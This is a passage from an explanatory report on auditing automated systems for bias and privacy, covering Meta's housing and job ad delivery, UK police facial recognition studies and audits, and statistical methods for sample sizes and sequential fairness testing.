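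Even for housing, every advert counted equally, whether it had 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could therefore have met the 81% target for race while leaving out the largest 19% of adverts. In a sample of US political adverts, which Imana and colleagues used as a stand-in, the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions. Nothing suggests that Meta did this, and Guidehouse could have checked by comparing the sizes of the adverts that passed with those that failed.

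### Whether equal delivery is equal treatment

The 10% threshold allows larger disparities than it appears to. If men and women are equally represented in the eligible audience, a variance of 10% means that one sex gets 40% of the impressions and the other 60%, an impact ratio of 0.67. The ratio reaches 0.8, the US benchmark for hiring, only when the variance falls to about 5.6%. Small groups can fare worse. In the race example above, the advert passes with a variance of 8% although Black users receive 9% of the impressions instead of 15%.

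The measure also doesn't show which group an advert is skewed towards. Every advert for homes in wealthy suburbs could lean 9% towards white users, and every advert for homes in poorer districts 9% towards Black users, without exceeding the limit. This would steer people towards different neighbourhoods, which is one of the oldest forms of housing discrimination. Meta's table for Guidehouse listed impressions for each group, so a reviewer could have looked for such patterns if the agreement had required it.

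The measure also counts impressions instead of people, so an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly equal. Equal shares may also mean fewer opportunities for everyone. In the paired tests, turning the system on reduced the number of people reached by about 10% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. With the hair product advert, both groups lost reach in four of six comparisons.

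Imana and colleagues show that this loss is avoidable. When they split the same budget equally between Black women, Black men, white women and white men, the adverts generally reached more people in every group than under Meta's system. The drawback is having to sort the audience openly by race and sex.

A platform could reasonably argue that showing people adverts for shoes that interest them treats everyone alike. The argument is much weaker for housing, even though Meta may well predict clicks accurately, because past clicks partly reflect which homes people saw or could afford before, and nobody can apply for a flat they don't know about. Even if housing adverts reach people equally, that does not show whether landlords answered their messages.

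### Tests from outside in Europe

The settlement covered only adverts shown in the United States. In Europe, the campaign group Global Witness challenged Meta's advert delivery. It bought Facebook adverts linking to real job vacancies, asked Meta to show them to adults in a given country without targeting either sex, and then read the breakdown by sex that Meta provides to advertisers. In its 2021 test in the United Kingdom, 96% of the people shown an advert for mechanics were men, and 95% of those shown one for nursery nurses were women. A difference in how many men and women use Facebook could not explain both figures. Global Witness found similar patterns in the Netherlands and France, and in 2023 it and local women's rights groups took the findings to the equality bodies in both countries.

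In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job adverts to Dutch users. France's Defender of Rights reached the same conclusion in October 2025 and gave Meta three months to report on what it would do. Meta said it disagreed with the French decision and was assessing its options. It had earlier told critics that it does not let advertisers target job adverts by sex, but this did not address the criticism, because Global Witness had not targeted its adverts by sex.

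These tests are cheap and don't need Meta's permission, but they can measure only what Meta reveals to advertisers, which includes age and sex but not race. The North Carolina method relied on racial data that European electoral rolls generally lack.

The two equality bodies decided whether the delivery was discriminatory, which the American settlement had left open. But their decisions are not binding, and they did not set a permitted variance or appoint anyone to measure it every few months. EU law separately requires yearly audits of very large platforms. For now, the simplest way to find out whether anything has changed would be to buy the same job adverts again.

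## Police facial recognition in the United Kingdom

Police forces in the United Kingdom use live facial recognition to search crowds for people who are wanted or missing. The cameras scan everyone who walks past, so they can breach the right to privacy even if they make no mistakes and treat all groups alike. Most tests and audits of these systems have been one-off checks, including a court case that one force lost in 2020 and a field study that led another force to stop using its cameras in 2025.

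### From a face in the crowd to a stop

The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) explains how the technology works. Before each deployment, officers compile a watchlist, mostly from custody photographs. Software converts each photograph into numbers that describe the face. Cameras on a van or a pole then film passers-by, and the software converts their faces in the same way and scores how similar each one is to each face on the watchlist. If a score exceeds a set threshold, the system alerts an officer.

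A low threshold catches more of the people on the watchlist but also produces more false alerts, in which the system mistakes a passer-by for someone else. The manufacturer usually suggests a threshold, and the police can change it in most systems.

The officer compares the two pictures. If they show different people, nothing more happens. If the officer thinks they match, colleagues nearby may stop the person, ask who they are, and use their powers to search or arrest. Kent Police require officers to consider the person, the system and the surroundings when they assess an alert. A woman who resembles someone on the watchlist may still have to convince the police in the street that she is someone else.

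### Why South Wales Police lost in court

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said facial recognition cameras had scanned him twice in Cardiff, once in a shopping street before Christmas 2017 and once outside an arms fair in March 2018. He sued South Wales Police with support from the campaign group Liberty. The High Court rejected his claim, but he won on three of his five grounds of appeal.

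The first was that the force had no adequate legal basis. Legal basis is one of the general tests for whether an interference with a right is a breach. The force relied on data protection law, a national code on surveillance cameras and its own policies. The Court of Appeal held that these left individual officers too much discretion over who could be on a watchlist and where the cameras could go.

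One of the force's documents allowed the police to put wanted people, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required" on a watchlist. The last category could cover anyone of interest to the police. On where the cameras could be used, the force could cite only a statement that it had used them at all types of event, from concerts to indoor arenas, which set no limit on where it could use them. The judges suggested, as an example, a rule that officers must have reasonable grounds to expect people on the watchlist at the location. They did not require a new Act of Parliament, because a force's published policies can count as law for this purpose if they are specific enough.

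Bridges lost on proportionality. The High Court had found that both deployments struck a fair balance because they were short, open and aimed at particular people, and the software discarded everyone else's faces almost instantly. The appeal judges left this finding in place, but noted that he had challenged only two specific occasions. They said that if someone challenged a general policy, it might be right to weigh its effect on everyone affected. An audit of a whole year's deployments is closer to that situation, so an auditor should not treat the judgment as settling whether those deployments were proportionate.

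### An equality duty that continues after purchase

The force also lost because it had not checked its software for bias. Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. This duty concerns process, not outcome, so the force had to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, and Bridges did not have to prove that it was.

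The force's supplier said it had trained the software on a wide range of ethnicities and roughly equal numbers of men and women, but it would not release the details, for commercial reasons. The Court of Appeal thought the refusal might be understandable, but held that the force could not pass its own duty on to a supplier. The force also relied on an officer reviewing every alert, which the court said was not enough because people also make mistakes in recognising faces.

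The third was a police officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. He found that 98.5% of the false alerts concerned people he classed as "white north European", and he concluded that he had seen no ethnic bias. But he did not know the ethnic mix of the people who had walked past the cameras. If 1.5% of them belonged to other ethnic groups, the false alert rates were equal. If 0.5% did, the rate for those groups was about three times the rate for white people, and if 10% did, it was about a seventh of the rate for white people.

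The force could not supply the missing number, because it deleted the faces that did not match. The judges considered this deletion a crucial privacy safeguard, so they did not want it to stop. Testers can avoid this problem by trying the software on volunteers whose sex and ethnicity they know.

The duty also continues for as long as the force uses the system. The South Wales supplier typically released a new version every year, with additional training. In practice, a force needs evidence about its own version, at its own threshold and with watchlists like its own, and needs to renew it when any of these changes.

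Essex Police kept its paperwork current but still lacked that evidence. Its equality assessment has gone through four versions since April 2023, according to the latest, *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026). The force started live deployments in August 2024 with software from the Israeli company Corsight. But Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that critics of the version campaigners obtained in 2025 said it relied entirely on tests of other software. The threshold of 0.6 that it cited as fair came from a test of the system used in London and South Wales, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Thresholds are specific to the software, so that test did not show whether Essex's own system was fair at 0.6.

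### Four thousand walks past a camera

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, tested the system used by police in London and South Wales. Mansfield (2023) reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. According to a police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, the main conclusion was that the live system has settings at which accuracy does not differ significantly between demographic groups.

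The National Physical Laboratory later ran Corsight's software on the same footage for its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The footage shows 401 volunteers, most of them actors and the rest police cadets, walking through the crowd at five real deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. They each made about ten walks, for a total of roughly 4,000. To measure how often the software recognised people, the testers added the volunteers' photographs to a watchlist of about 180,000 custody images, divided equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. To measure false alerts, they removed the volunteers' photographs, so that any match was a mistake.

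These are the results with the full watchlist:

| Threshold | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly identified, everyone | 95.4% | 93.8% | 91.7% | 89.3% | 86.7% |
| False alerts, Black women | 10.24% | 5.02% | 2.67% | 0.83% | 0.33% |
| False alerts, Black men | 3.14% | 1.76% | 0.59% | 0.20% | 0% |
| False alerts, Asian women | 4.34% | 0.75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False alerts, Asian men | 2.00% | 0.67% | 0.44% | 0.22% | 0% |
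| False alerts, white women | 0.24% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False alerts, white men | 0.35% | 0.23% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 40, Black women set off false alerts about 40 times as often as white women. The differences in false alerts are statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below. They are not statistically significant at 55, the setting Essex Police uses, and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) considers the software equitable at that setting.

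That verdict rests on seven false alerts at a threshold of 55, which involved only three volunteers. The published rates imply that one Black woman set off a false alert on five of her ten walks, and that an Asian man and a Black man set off one each. Three people are too few to establish or rule out a difference between groups. The pattern at lower thresholds is a good reason to suspect that a gap remains, although false alerts are much rarer for everyone at 55.

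The NPL's definition of "equitable" allows a significant difference between groups if the consequences are negligible. It judges this partly by a police guideline that false alerts should normally stay below 1 in 1,000. A shorter watchlist contains fewer faces to confuse with a passer-by, so the NPL assumes that false alerts fall in proportion to the list's length. At a threshold of 50, it expects a false alert on about 1 in 375 passes by Black women with a watchlist of 18,000, which it calls not equitable, and on about 1 in 3,700 with a watchlist of 1,800, which it calls equitable. The relative gap between Black and white women is the same with both lists.

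Real watchlists are unlikely to be as balanced as the one in the test. If strangers tend to be mistaken for people of similar age, sex and ethnicity, a watchlist of mostly young Black men will cause more false alerts for young Black men who walk past. The NPL acknowledges that a watchlist's composition can affect the differences between groups. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says the force does not routinely record the demographics of its watchlists, so an auditor would struggle to apply the laboratory rates to Essex.

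### Bias in the national database search

Police also use retrospective facial recognition, which compares a picture from an investigation, such as a still from a shop's camera, with a database of photographs. A 2023 study by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) found no demographic differences in the retrospective system it tested. But in October 2025 the NPL (2025) reported bias in different software, made by Cognitec, which forces throughout the country use to search the Police National Database.

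Officials said in *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* that they were confident training and working practices protect the public from this bias, but they also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the problem only about a week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The ICO was disappointed that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. A regulator that depends on the police to disclose such results can miss a serious problem.

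An error in a retrospective search can have more serious consequences than a short conversation in the street. In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Wilding and Booth mention a man whom police arrested for a burglary in a city he had never visited, 100 miles away. The software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

### The field study that stopped the cameras

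Essex also commissioned a field study from the University of Cambridge, in which 188 actors walked past working police cameras in Chelmsford. Biometric Update reports that at a threshold of 55 the system identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist, compared with 89% in the NPL's test. The NPL's test took place in favourable conditions. It used clear photographs taken on the same day, the weather was bright, and the testers had asked people not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. In ordinary police use, people may be looking at their phones and the watchlist photographs may be many years old.

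According to Wilding and Booth, the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than other participants. A Black offender is therefore more likely to be caught than a white one who walks past the same camera, although this difference does not make the system harsher on innocent Black people. The watchlist can also include missing people, for whom a lower chance of recognition is a disadvantage.

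The NPL and Cambridge studies disagree less than it seems. In the NPL's test at a threshold of 55, the software recognised Black men most often (94%) and white men least often (86%). The difference was not statistically significant, and some of it may have arisen because more Black volunteers took part on the day when recognition was best. The NPL's result is therefore too uncertain to refute the one from Cambridge.

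False alerts were rare in Chelmsford. The system misidentified six people, and four of them were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the sample. If the errors fell at random, the chance of four or more out of six would be

15 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25⁵ × 0.75 + 0.25⁶ ≈ 0.04

The Cambridge researchers also thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this. Essex Police still told the public that neither study had found evidence of disproportionate false identifications. That summarises the Cambridge study too favourably, and the NPL's test also found significant differences at lower thresholds.

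Essex Police last used its cameras on 26 August 2025 and paused deployments after receiving the Cambridge results. The public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the regulator published its audit. The force asked its supplier to improve the software and consulted an ethics committee and the Police Chief Scientific Adviser. The adviser recommended against setting the match threshold above 55, because the police would miss more offenders who are a threat to the public. In the NPL's test, raising the threshold from 55 to 60 reduced correct identifications by less than three percentage points and false alerts from seven to two, so the choice of threshold is partly a judgement about which errors matter more.

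Essex kept the threshold at 55 and has resumed deployments. It was reassured partly by its own records, which showed no disparity after an alert, a stop or an arrest. But these records cover only people who set off an alert, so they cannot show whom the system missed. The South Wales officer's review had the same weakness. The supplier says it has made improvements. If Essex now runs the improved version, both studies describe an older one and the force needs a new test.

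### Four false alerts in two and a half million faces

Unlike tests, deployment records show what happened to the public. Jennings reports these results for Essex Police's first year of using facial recognition. The later figures come from Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

| | August 2024 to August 2025 | After resuming |
| --- | --- | --- |
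| Deployments | 76 | 22 |
| Faces scanned | 2,586,230 | 353,000 |
| Correct alerts | 350 | 173 |
| False alerts | 4 | 0 |
| Arrests | 120 | 57 |

This is a large change from the early years. In the South Wales review, 72% of the alerts were false. Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that only eight of 42 matches at six trials in London were correct.

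The Essex cameras also produced fewer false alerts than the laboratory test would suggest. With a watchlist of 1,800 and a threshold of 55, the NPL expects one false alert per 57,000 passes. At that rate Essex would have had about 45 in the first year, but it recorded four. Its watchlists may have been shorter, or the cameras may have scanned many people more than once, which would inflate the count of faces. Poor conditions could also reduce both false and correct alerts.

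In an invented example, a force scans 34,000 faces in one day, about the Essex average, and a tenth of the passers-by are Black. The force could expect 0.6 false alerts that day at the NPL's rate, or 0.05 at the rate Essex recorded. Most days would have no false alerts, and a single one would not be evidence of a difference between groups.

Combining a full year's false alerts does very little to reveal racial disparity, and even a threefold difference in risk would quite often go undetected. Suppose there are four false alerts in a year, as in Essex, and 10% of passers-by are Black. If everyone faces the same risk, the chance that none of the four people is Black is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If Black passers-by face three times the risk of everyone else, they would account for a quarter of false alerts on average, and the chance that none of the four is Black would still be 0.75⁴, or 32%.

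The absence of false alerts since Essex resumed deployments does not prove that the system has improved. At the old rate, the 353,000 faces scanned since then would produce about half a false alert on average, and the chance of none would be 58%.

Of the 173 recent alerts, 143 led officers to intervene. An auditor should ask what happened after the other 30, and how the force knows those alerts were correct if nobody spoke to the people flagged. The auditor should also examine the interventions that did not end in an arrest. Some may have been missing people whom the police helped, or offenders complying with a court order, but others may have been people with no reason to be on the list.

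### Auditing necessity and proportionality

A privacy audit of these cameras starts with the watchlist. On the Cardiff shopping street in 2017, South Wales Police looked for one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 other suspects. The last group was in effect every suspect in the force's area. An auditor can draw fifty names from such a list and check why each person was on it, how serious the suspected offence was, and whether the police still wanted them that day. Essex Police now limits its lists to five categories. One covers people who present a risk of harm to themselves or others, and an auditor would need to check how strictly officers interpret it.

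The auditor would then compare the choice of place with the watchlist. If officers put the van outside a station because they had intelligence that several wanted people were there, they have a reason the auditor can verify. If they chose it because it was busy, the scan looks more like a search of the general public. As *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) points out, the location can place an unequal burden on marginalised communities even if the software is unbiased. A map of a year's deployments would help show this without requiring data on individuals.

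An auditor needs access to the system itself to check that data has been deleted. South Wales Police deleted unmatched faces immediately, pictures linked to an alert within 24 hours, and camera footage after 31 days. An auditor could test this by walking past the cameras and then searching the system for her own face. The force also deleted its watchlists within 24 hours, which protects the people on them but could prevent an auditor from examining the lists a year later. It solved this sensibly in October 2018 by starting to record the reference number of each person listed, so that it could reconstruct the list from its main database.

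The auditor can easily check the notices by approaching the cameras from every direction and noting whether she can read a sign in time to turn back. South Wales Police announced deployments on social media and displayed large signs on the vans and about 100 metres from the cameras. But Bridges said he saw no sign until he was close to the van, and the Court of Appeal thought it likely that many people do not realise the cameras have scanned them.

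Complaints are a limited source of evidence because people who do not know they were scanned will not complain. The High Court nevertheless counted it in the force's favour that nobody except Bridges had complained. People whom officers stop by mistake are a better source. An auditor could ask them whether they knew how to complain, whether the officers explained the alert, and how long the mistake took to clear up.

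The first audit of police facial recognition by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) appeared in August 2025. It covered South Wales and Gwent, and its scope was agreed with the forces, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*. The ICO also audited Essex with the force's consent, on a date that its *Essex Police* (2026) gives as 17 March 2026. It found a reasonable level of assurance for live recognition and a high level for retrospective searches. Essex had stopped its deployments by then, as the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms. The ratings concern how the force manages data protection and do little to assess whether it should have scanned two and a half million faces.

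Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO has audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was better for live than for retrospective recognition. Only a second round of audits would show whether the forces have put the recommendations into practice.

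*A sociotechnical audit* (Radiya-Dixit and Neff, 2023) assessed British police deployments of facial recognition against legal and ethical standards and concluded that they did not meet the minimum. A force whose system does well in a laboratory test can still fail such an audit, because accuracy does not establish that the police had a proper legal basis or gave people a way to challenge a mistake.

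### The police case

The police argue that the cameras help them find people they would otherwise struggle to locate. In London, the cameras led to more than 1,300 arrests between January 2024 and September 2025, for crimes including rape and domestic abuse, according to Home Office figures in Wilding and Booth. Essex Police add that the technology frees officers for other work and is often less intrusive than the alternatives. That could well be true for someone whose home the police would otherwise watch, but the shoppers whose faces they scan do not share that benefit.

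The number of arrests alone does not show that facial recognition was necessary. Essex Police arrested 120 people in its first year of using the technology, one for every 21,500 faces scanned. To estimate how many of them the police could have found by visiting their homes, an auditor could take a sample of the arrests and check what officers had tried beforehand. If they had visited three addresses without success, the case for the cameras is strong.

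Supporters also point out that people are bad at matching faces. Policing Insight cites two standard tests in which people comparing pairs of faces had error rates of up to 32.5% and 34%. These results are a fair reason not to assume that an officer with a stack of photographs would do better. But they also cast doubt on one of the main safeguards, which requires an officer to compare two faces before deciding whether to act on an alert.

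### What Parliament's committee recommended

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, lists scanning faces in public without consent among the uses of AI that affect human rights. The committee of MPs and peers found existing law patchy and confused, with many regulators and none to coordinate them. It called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses, and strong sanctions for organisations whose AI damages people's rights.

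The committee also objected that technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. It wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm. This would address a problem the Bridges judgment left open. A police force must satisfy itself that its software is not biased, but the supplier can refuse to reveal how it trained the software.

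On 4 November the government published its plans for police use in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), its response to a separate consultation. It intends to legislate for specific powers and obligations and create an independent body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. The proposals are still high-level. If the new law lets this body audit forces but does not require it to do so at regular intervals, its audits could remain as occasional as the present ones, while the number of camera vans is due to rise from 10 to 50.

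## How much data an audit needs and how often to repeat it

Essex Police's cameras produced four false alerts in a year, too few to show whether false alerts are equally likely for Black and white passers-by. An auditor usually has more decisions to count when examining hiring tools and benefit scores, but often still too few. She can calculate how many decisions she needs before she starts the audit.

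### From a two-point gap to 3,200 people

Suppose that, in the long run, a hiring tool shortlists 10% of men and 8% of women. The impact ratio is 0.80, exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule. The auditor sees only one period's applicants, and chance pushes both rates up or down, so she may miss the difference. The probability that she detects a difference of a given size is the power of the test, and the usual target is 80%. Chance can also lead her to report a difference when a tool treats both sexes alike. The probability of this is the false alarm rate, which auditors usually hold at 5%.

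With *n* people in each group and selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the observed gap (roughly, its typical distance from the true gap) is

√([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*)

At the 5% level, the auditor reports a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In 80% of samples, the observed gap falls no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one. The true gap therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, and solving for *n* gives

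*n* = 2.80² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For rates of 10% and 8%, this comes to about 3,200 men and 3,200 women. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general formula that first subtracts the gap the auditor will tolerate. If she tolerates one percentage point, only one of the two points is left to detect, and the required sample quadruples to about 12,800 per group.

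Audits of tools with the same impact ratio can need very different sample sizes. A tool that selects 90% of men and 72% of women also has a ratio of 0.80, but about 70 people per group are enough to detect a gap of 18 percentage points.

Comparing error rates requires data on more people than comparing selection rates, because only people with the relevant outcome count. In an income prediction example, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many people to compare true positive rates as selection rates. The auditor may also have to wait years for the outcomes, as with the federal prison score.

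The formula assumes that the records are independent, but in records like Barcelona's the same candidate can appear many times. If 100 candidates have ten records each, and the correlation between any two of a candidate's results is 0.3, the 1,000 records carry about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 270 independent ones.

### "No significant difference" in a small service

If only 500 men and 500 women apply each year, a yearly audit has about 20% power to detect a difference between shortlisting rates of 10% for men and 8% for women. About four in five such audits would report no significant difference, even though the tool shortlists women a fifth less often than men.

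Suppose the auditor counts 50 men and 40 women on the shortlist. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −1.5 to 5.5 percentage points. These figures are consistent with a tool that slightly favours women or one that shortlists women about half as often as men. "No significant difference" here means that the auditor could not tell whether the tool favours either sex. A careful auditor would publish the interval and add that she had a good chance of detecting a gap only if it was about five points or more.

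Collecting more data on the larger group has limited benefit. With 500 women and an unlimited number of men, the power is still only 38%. For very small groups, even total exclusion may not be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) works out this limit for different group sizes and selection rates. If a tool normally selects 10% of applicants, the chance that it selects nobody from a group of 28 is 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%, so the group needs at least 29 members for total exclusion to be significant at the 5% level.

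Small groups are common once an auditor combines characteristics. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, divided patients into 78 subgroups. The median subgroup had 308 patients and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. Detecting a five-point gap in error rates with 80% power would have required roughly 8,000 patients per group, more than any subgroup had.

A small service can pool its figures with those of other services that use the same version of the system, or submit pairs of test applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. It can also read the files, since one letter that gives an unlawful reason for a rejection is evidence of a breach, however few cases the service has.

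### The cost of looking every month

An auditor who wants to catch problems early will be tempted to test more often. If she runs a separate test on each month's applicants at the 5% level, and the tool is fair all year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

If an audit makes one independent comparison a month at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. With five comparisons a month, it is 95%. Re-testing data as it accumulates also inflates the false alarm rate, though by less, because successive tests share most of their data. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) simulated trials with 20 looks at the accumulating results. Without any correction, the false alarm rate was 13% to 15%, against a target of 2.5%.

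The simplest remedy is for the auditor to divide the 5% significance threshold by 12 and report a difference only if a month's result is significant at the 0.42% level. This keeps the yearly false alarm rate just below 5%, but detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 8% then takes about 5,600 people per group every month instead of 3,200.

Planned interim tests use the data better because each look includes everything so far. The auditor fixes the maximum sample and the number of looks in advance, divides the 5% between them, and stops early if a result crosses that look's threshold. If she reaches the maximum without crossing one, she reports no significant difference. Two classic ways of dividing the 5% between four quarterly looks are:

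| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter | 1.8% | 0.005% |
| Second quarter | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Third quarter | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Fourth quarter | 1.8% | 4.3% |

The levels add up to more than 5% because the tests overlap. Pocock's rule gives a better chance of stopping early. O'Brien and Fleming's rule makes an early stop very unlikely, but its last test is almost as powerful as a single test, so it generally needs a smaller maximum sample. For one clinical trial design with ten looks at the data, *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) gives maximums of 205 recorded events under O'Brien–Fleming and 245 under Pocock.

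Both rules suit an audit with a fixed end. But a hiring tool may run for years, and an auditor may want to check the data again after a newspaper story. She therefore needs a test that stays valid however often she checks and whenever she stops.

### Auditing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, treat the audit as a game. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on one man and one woman at a time. After each pair she multiplies her wealth by

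1 + *λ* × (man's result − woman's result)

where a result is 1 for someone the tool shortlists and 0 for anyone else. The stake, *λ*, is her choice, but she has to fix it before she sees the pair. With a stake of 0.5 on the tool favouring men, the first six pairs might go like this:

| Pair | Man | Woman | Multiply by | Wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Shortlisted | Rejected | 1.5 | 1.50 |
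| 2 | Rejected | Rejected | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Shortlisted | Rejected | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | Rejected | Shortlisted | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | Shortlisted | Rejected | 1.5 | 1.69 |
| 6 | Shortlisted | Rejected | 1.5 | 2.53 |

If the tool selects men and women at the same rate, wins and losses are equally likely and her wealth stays the same on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. So she can check her wealth after every pair, report a disparity if it reaches 20, and keep the false alarm rate at 5% or less. In this run she would need six more wins in a row to reach 20.

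The size of the stake matters. For rates of 10% and 8%, the best fixed stake is about 0.12, which takes roughly 2,500 pairs on average to reach 20. A stake of 0.5 would gradually ruin the auditor even though the tool does favour men, because a win followed by a loss leaves her with three-quarters of what she had. She does not know the rates in advance, so Chugg and colleagues start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each pair.

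In one experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. Their betting test detected the switch and kept false alarms within the limit. But the test is not guaranteed to catch a gap that opens and later closes, so a tool that disadvantaged women for one spring could go undetected. To ignore small gaps, the auditor subtracts the tolerated gap from each difference. The 5% limit on false alarms covers only one run of the test. *What Changed?* (2026) points out, for a related method, that an auditor who restarts after each alarm has to divide the permitted error among the runs, for example 2.5% for the first and 1.25% for the second.

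This flexibility can reduce statistical power. Sokolova and Sokolov found that, with 20 planned looks, planned interim tests had a power of 86.1% and a betting test had 72.3%. Under continuous monitoring, the betting test had more power. An auditor who knows she will look four times should therefore plan four interim tests, and use a betting test only for systems she monitors continuously.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) shows how far such methods can reduce the number of cases. It tested models that predict income, tolerating a gap of five points between men and women. Gaps of 17 points took about 200 queries to detect. Gaps of 9 points took about 2,400, and 25% to 30% of those audits ended without a conclusion. A conventional test on 4,000 cases gave the right answer at least 95% of the time. The paper's stopping rule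 also lacks the exact guarantee of the betting test.

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) let the auditor choose each new case based on earlier results. This sometimes produced a valid finding from as few as 20 cases, because the auditor could concentrate on the kinds of case where the system did badly. But weaker auditing strategies often passed systems that had a serious fault, so a pass means only that the auditor found nothing with that particular search.

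### Choosing when to audit

Laws differ on when to repeat an audit. According to Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Canada's directive on automated decisions requires a review on a schedule and also when the system changes, whereas New York's hiring law goes only by the calendar. Each possible rule has its own weakness:

| When to audit | Advantage | Weakness |
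| --- | --- | --- |
| At fixed dates | The organisation cannot easily postpone it | A small service may have too little data |
| After a number of decisions | Every audit has the planned power | A service with 40 female applicants a month waits almost seven years for 3,200 |
| After a change of version or use | The results describe the system people now face | Gradual shifts do not trigger it, and nobody may announce the change |
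| After complaints | It can reveal harm that nobody was measuring | People who do not know about the system do not complain |
| When monitoring crosses a limit | It can react within days | False alarms, and blindness to anything the monitoring does not count |

More frequent audits can stop a fault sooner, but each has less data and so less statistical power to detect it. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply each month, and a fault starts to keep eight women a month off the shortlist. If the fault begins at a random moment, it has lasted half an interval on average when the audited period ends. If the report then takes three months and the first audit detects the fault, a yearly audit stops it after an average of 9 months (6 + 3), with 72 women affected, and a quarterly audit after 4.5 months (1.5 + 3), with 36 affected. But a quarterly audit has only 1,200 applicants per group, which gives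 it a 40% chance of detecting a gap between shortlisting rates of 10% for men and 8% for women, even if the gap lasts the whole quarter. A yearly audit has 4,800 per group and a 93% chance of detecting the same gap if it lasts the whole year.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns developers of the most advanced models that auditing too rarely lets weaknesses persist, while auditing too often raises costs and causes "assurance fatigue". It recommends a yearly cycle for governance and stable controls. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes setting the interval by how fast each element changes and adding reviews after events such as new releases.

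*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) goes further, proposing that auditors continuously monitor systems for the risk that they breach set limits. Auditors can monitor selection rates this way, but they cannot continuously interview investigators or reconsider whether a policy is proportionate. Badly chosen limits can also make monitoring useless. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulates 30 days of monitoring during which nothing changed. A measure widely used in industry raised an alarm on all 30 days when there were 50 people a day, but on none when there were 300.

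After an alarm, the auditor should test new data. The figures that triggered the alarm were picked out because they were extreme, so retesting them will tend to confirm it even if it was a fluke.

For most systems, it makes sense to require a full audit every year and another after any change of version or use. Between audits, the organisation could run a planned or betting test on the decisions as they accumulate. Complaints would first lead to a reading of the files, because a handful of complaints is poor statistical evidence but may point directly to the fault.

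### Combining several years

A service with 500 applicants per group each year needs more than six years to reach 3,200. Adding the years together can produce a gap that was not present in any single year. In an invented case, an employer selects 20% of both sexes in the first year, when 800 men and 200 women apply, and 10% of both in the second, when 200 men and 800 women apply. The totals are 180 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.67, although men and women were selected at the same rate in each year. A gap that favours men in one year and women in the next may also cancel out in the total.

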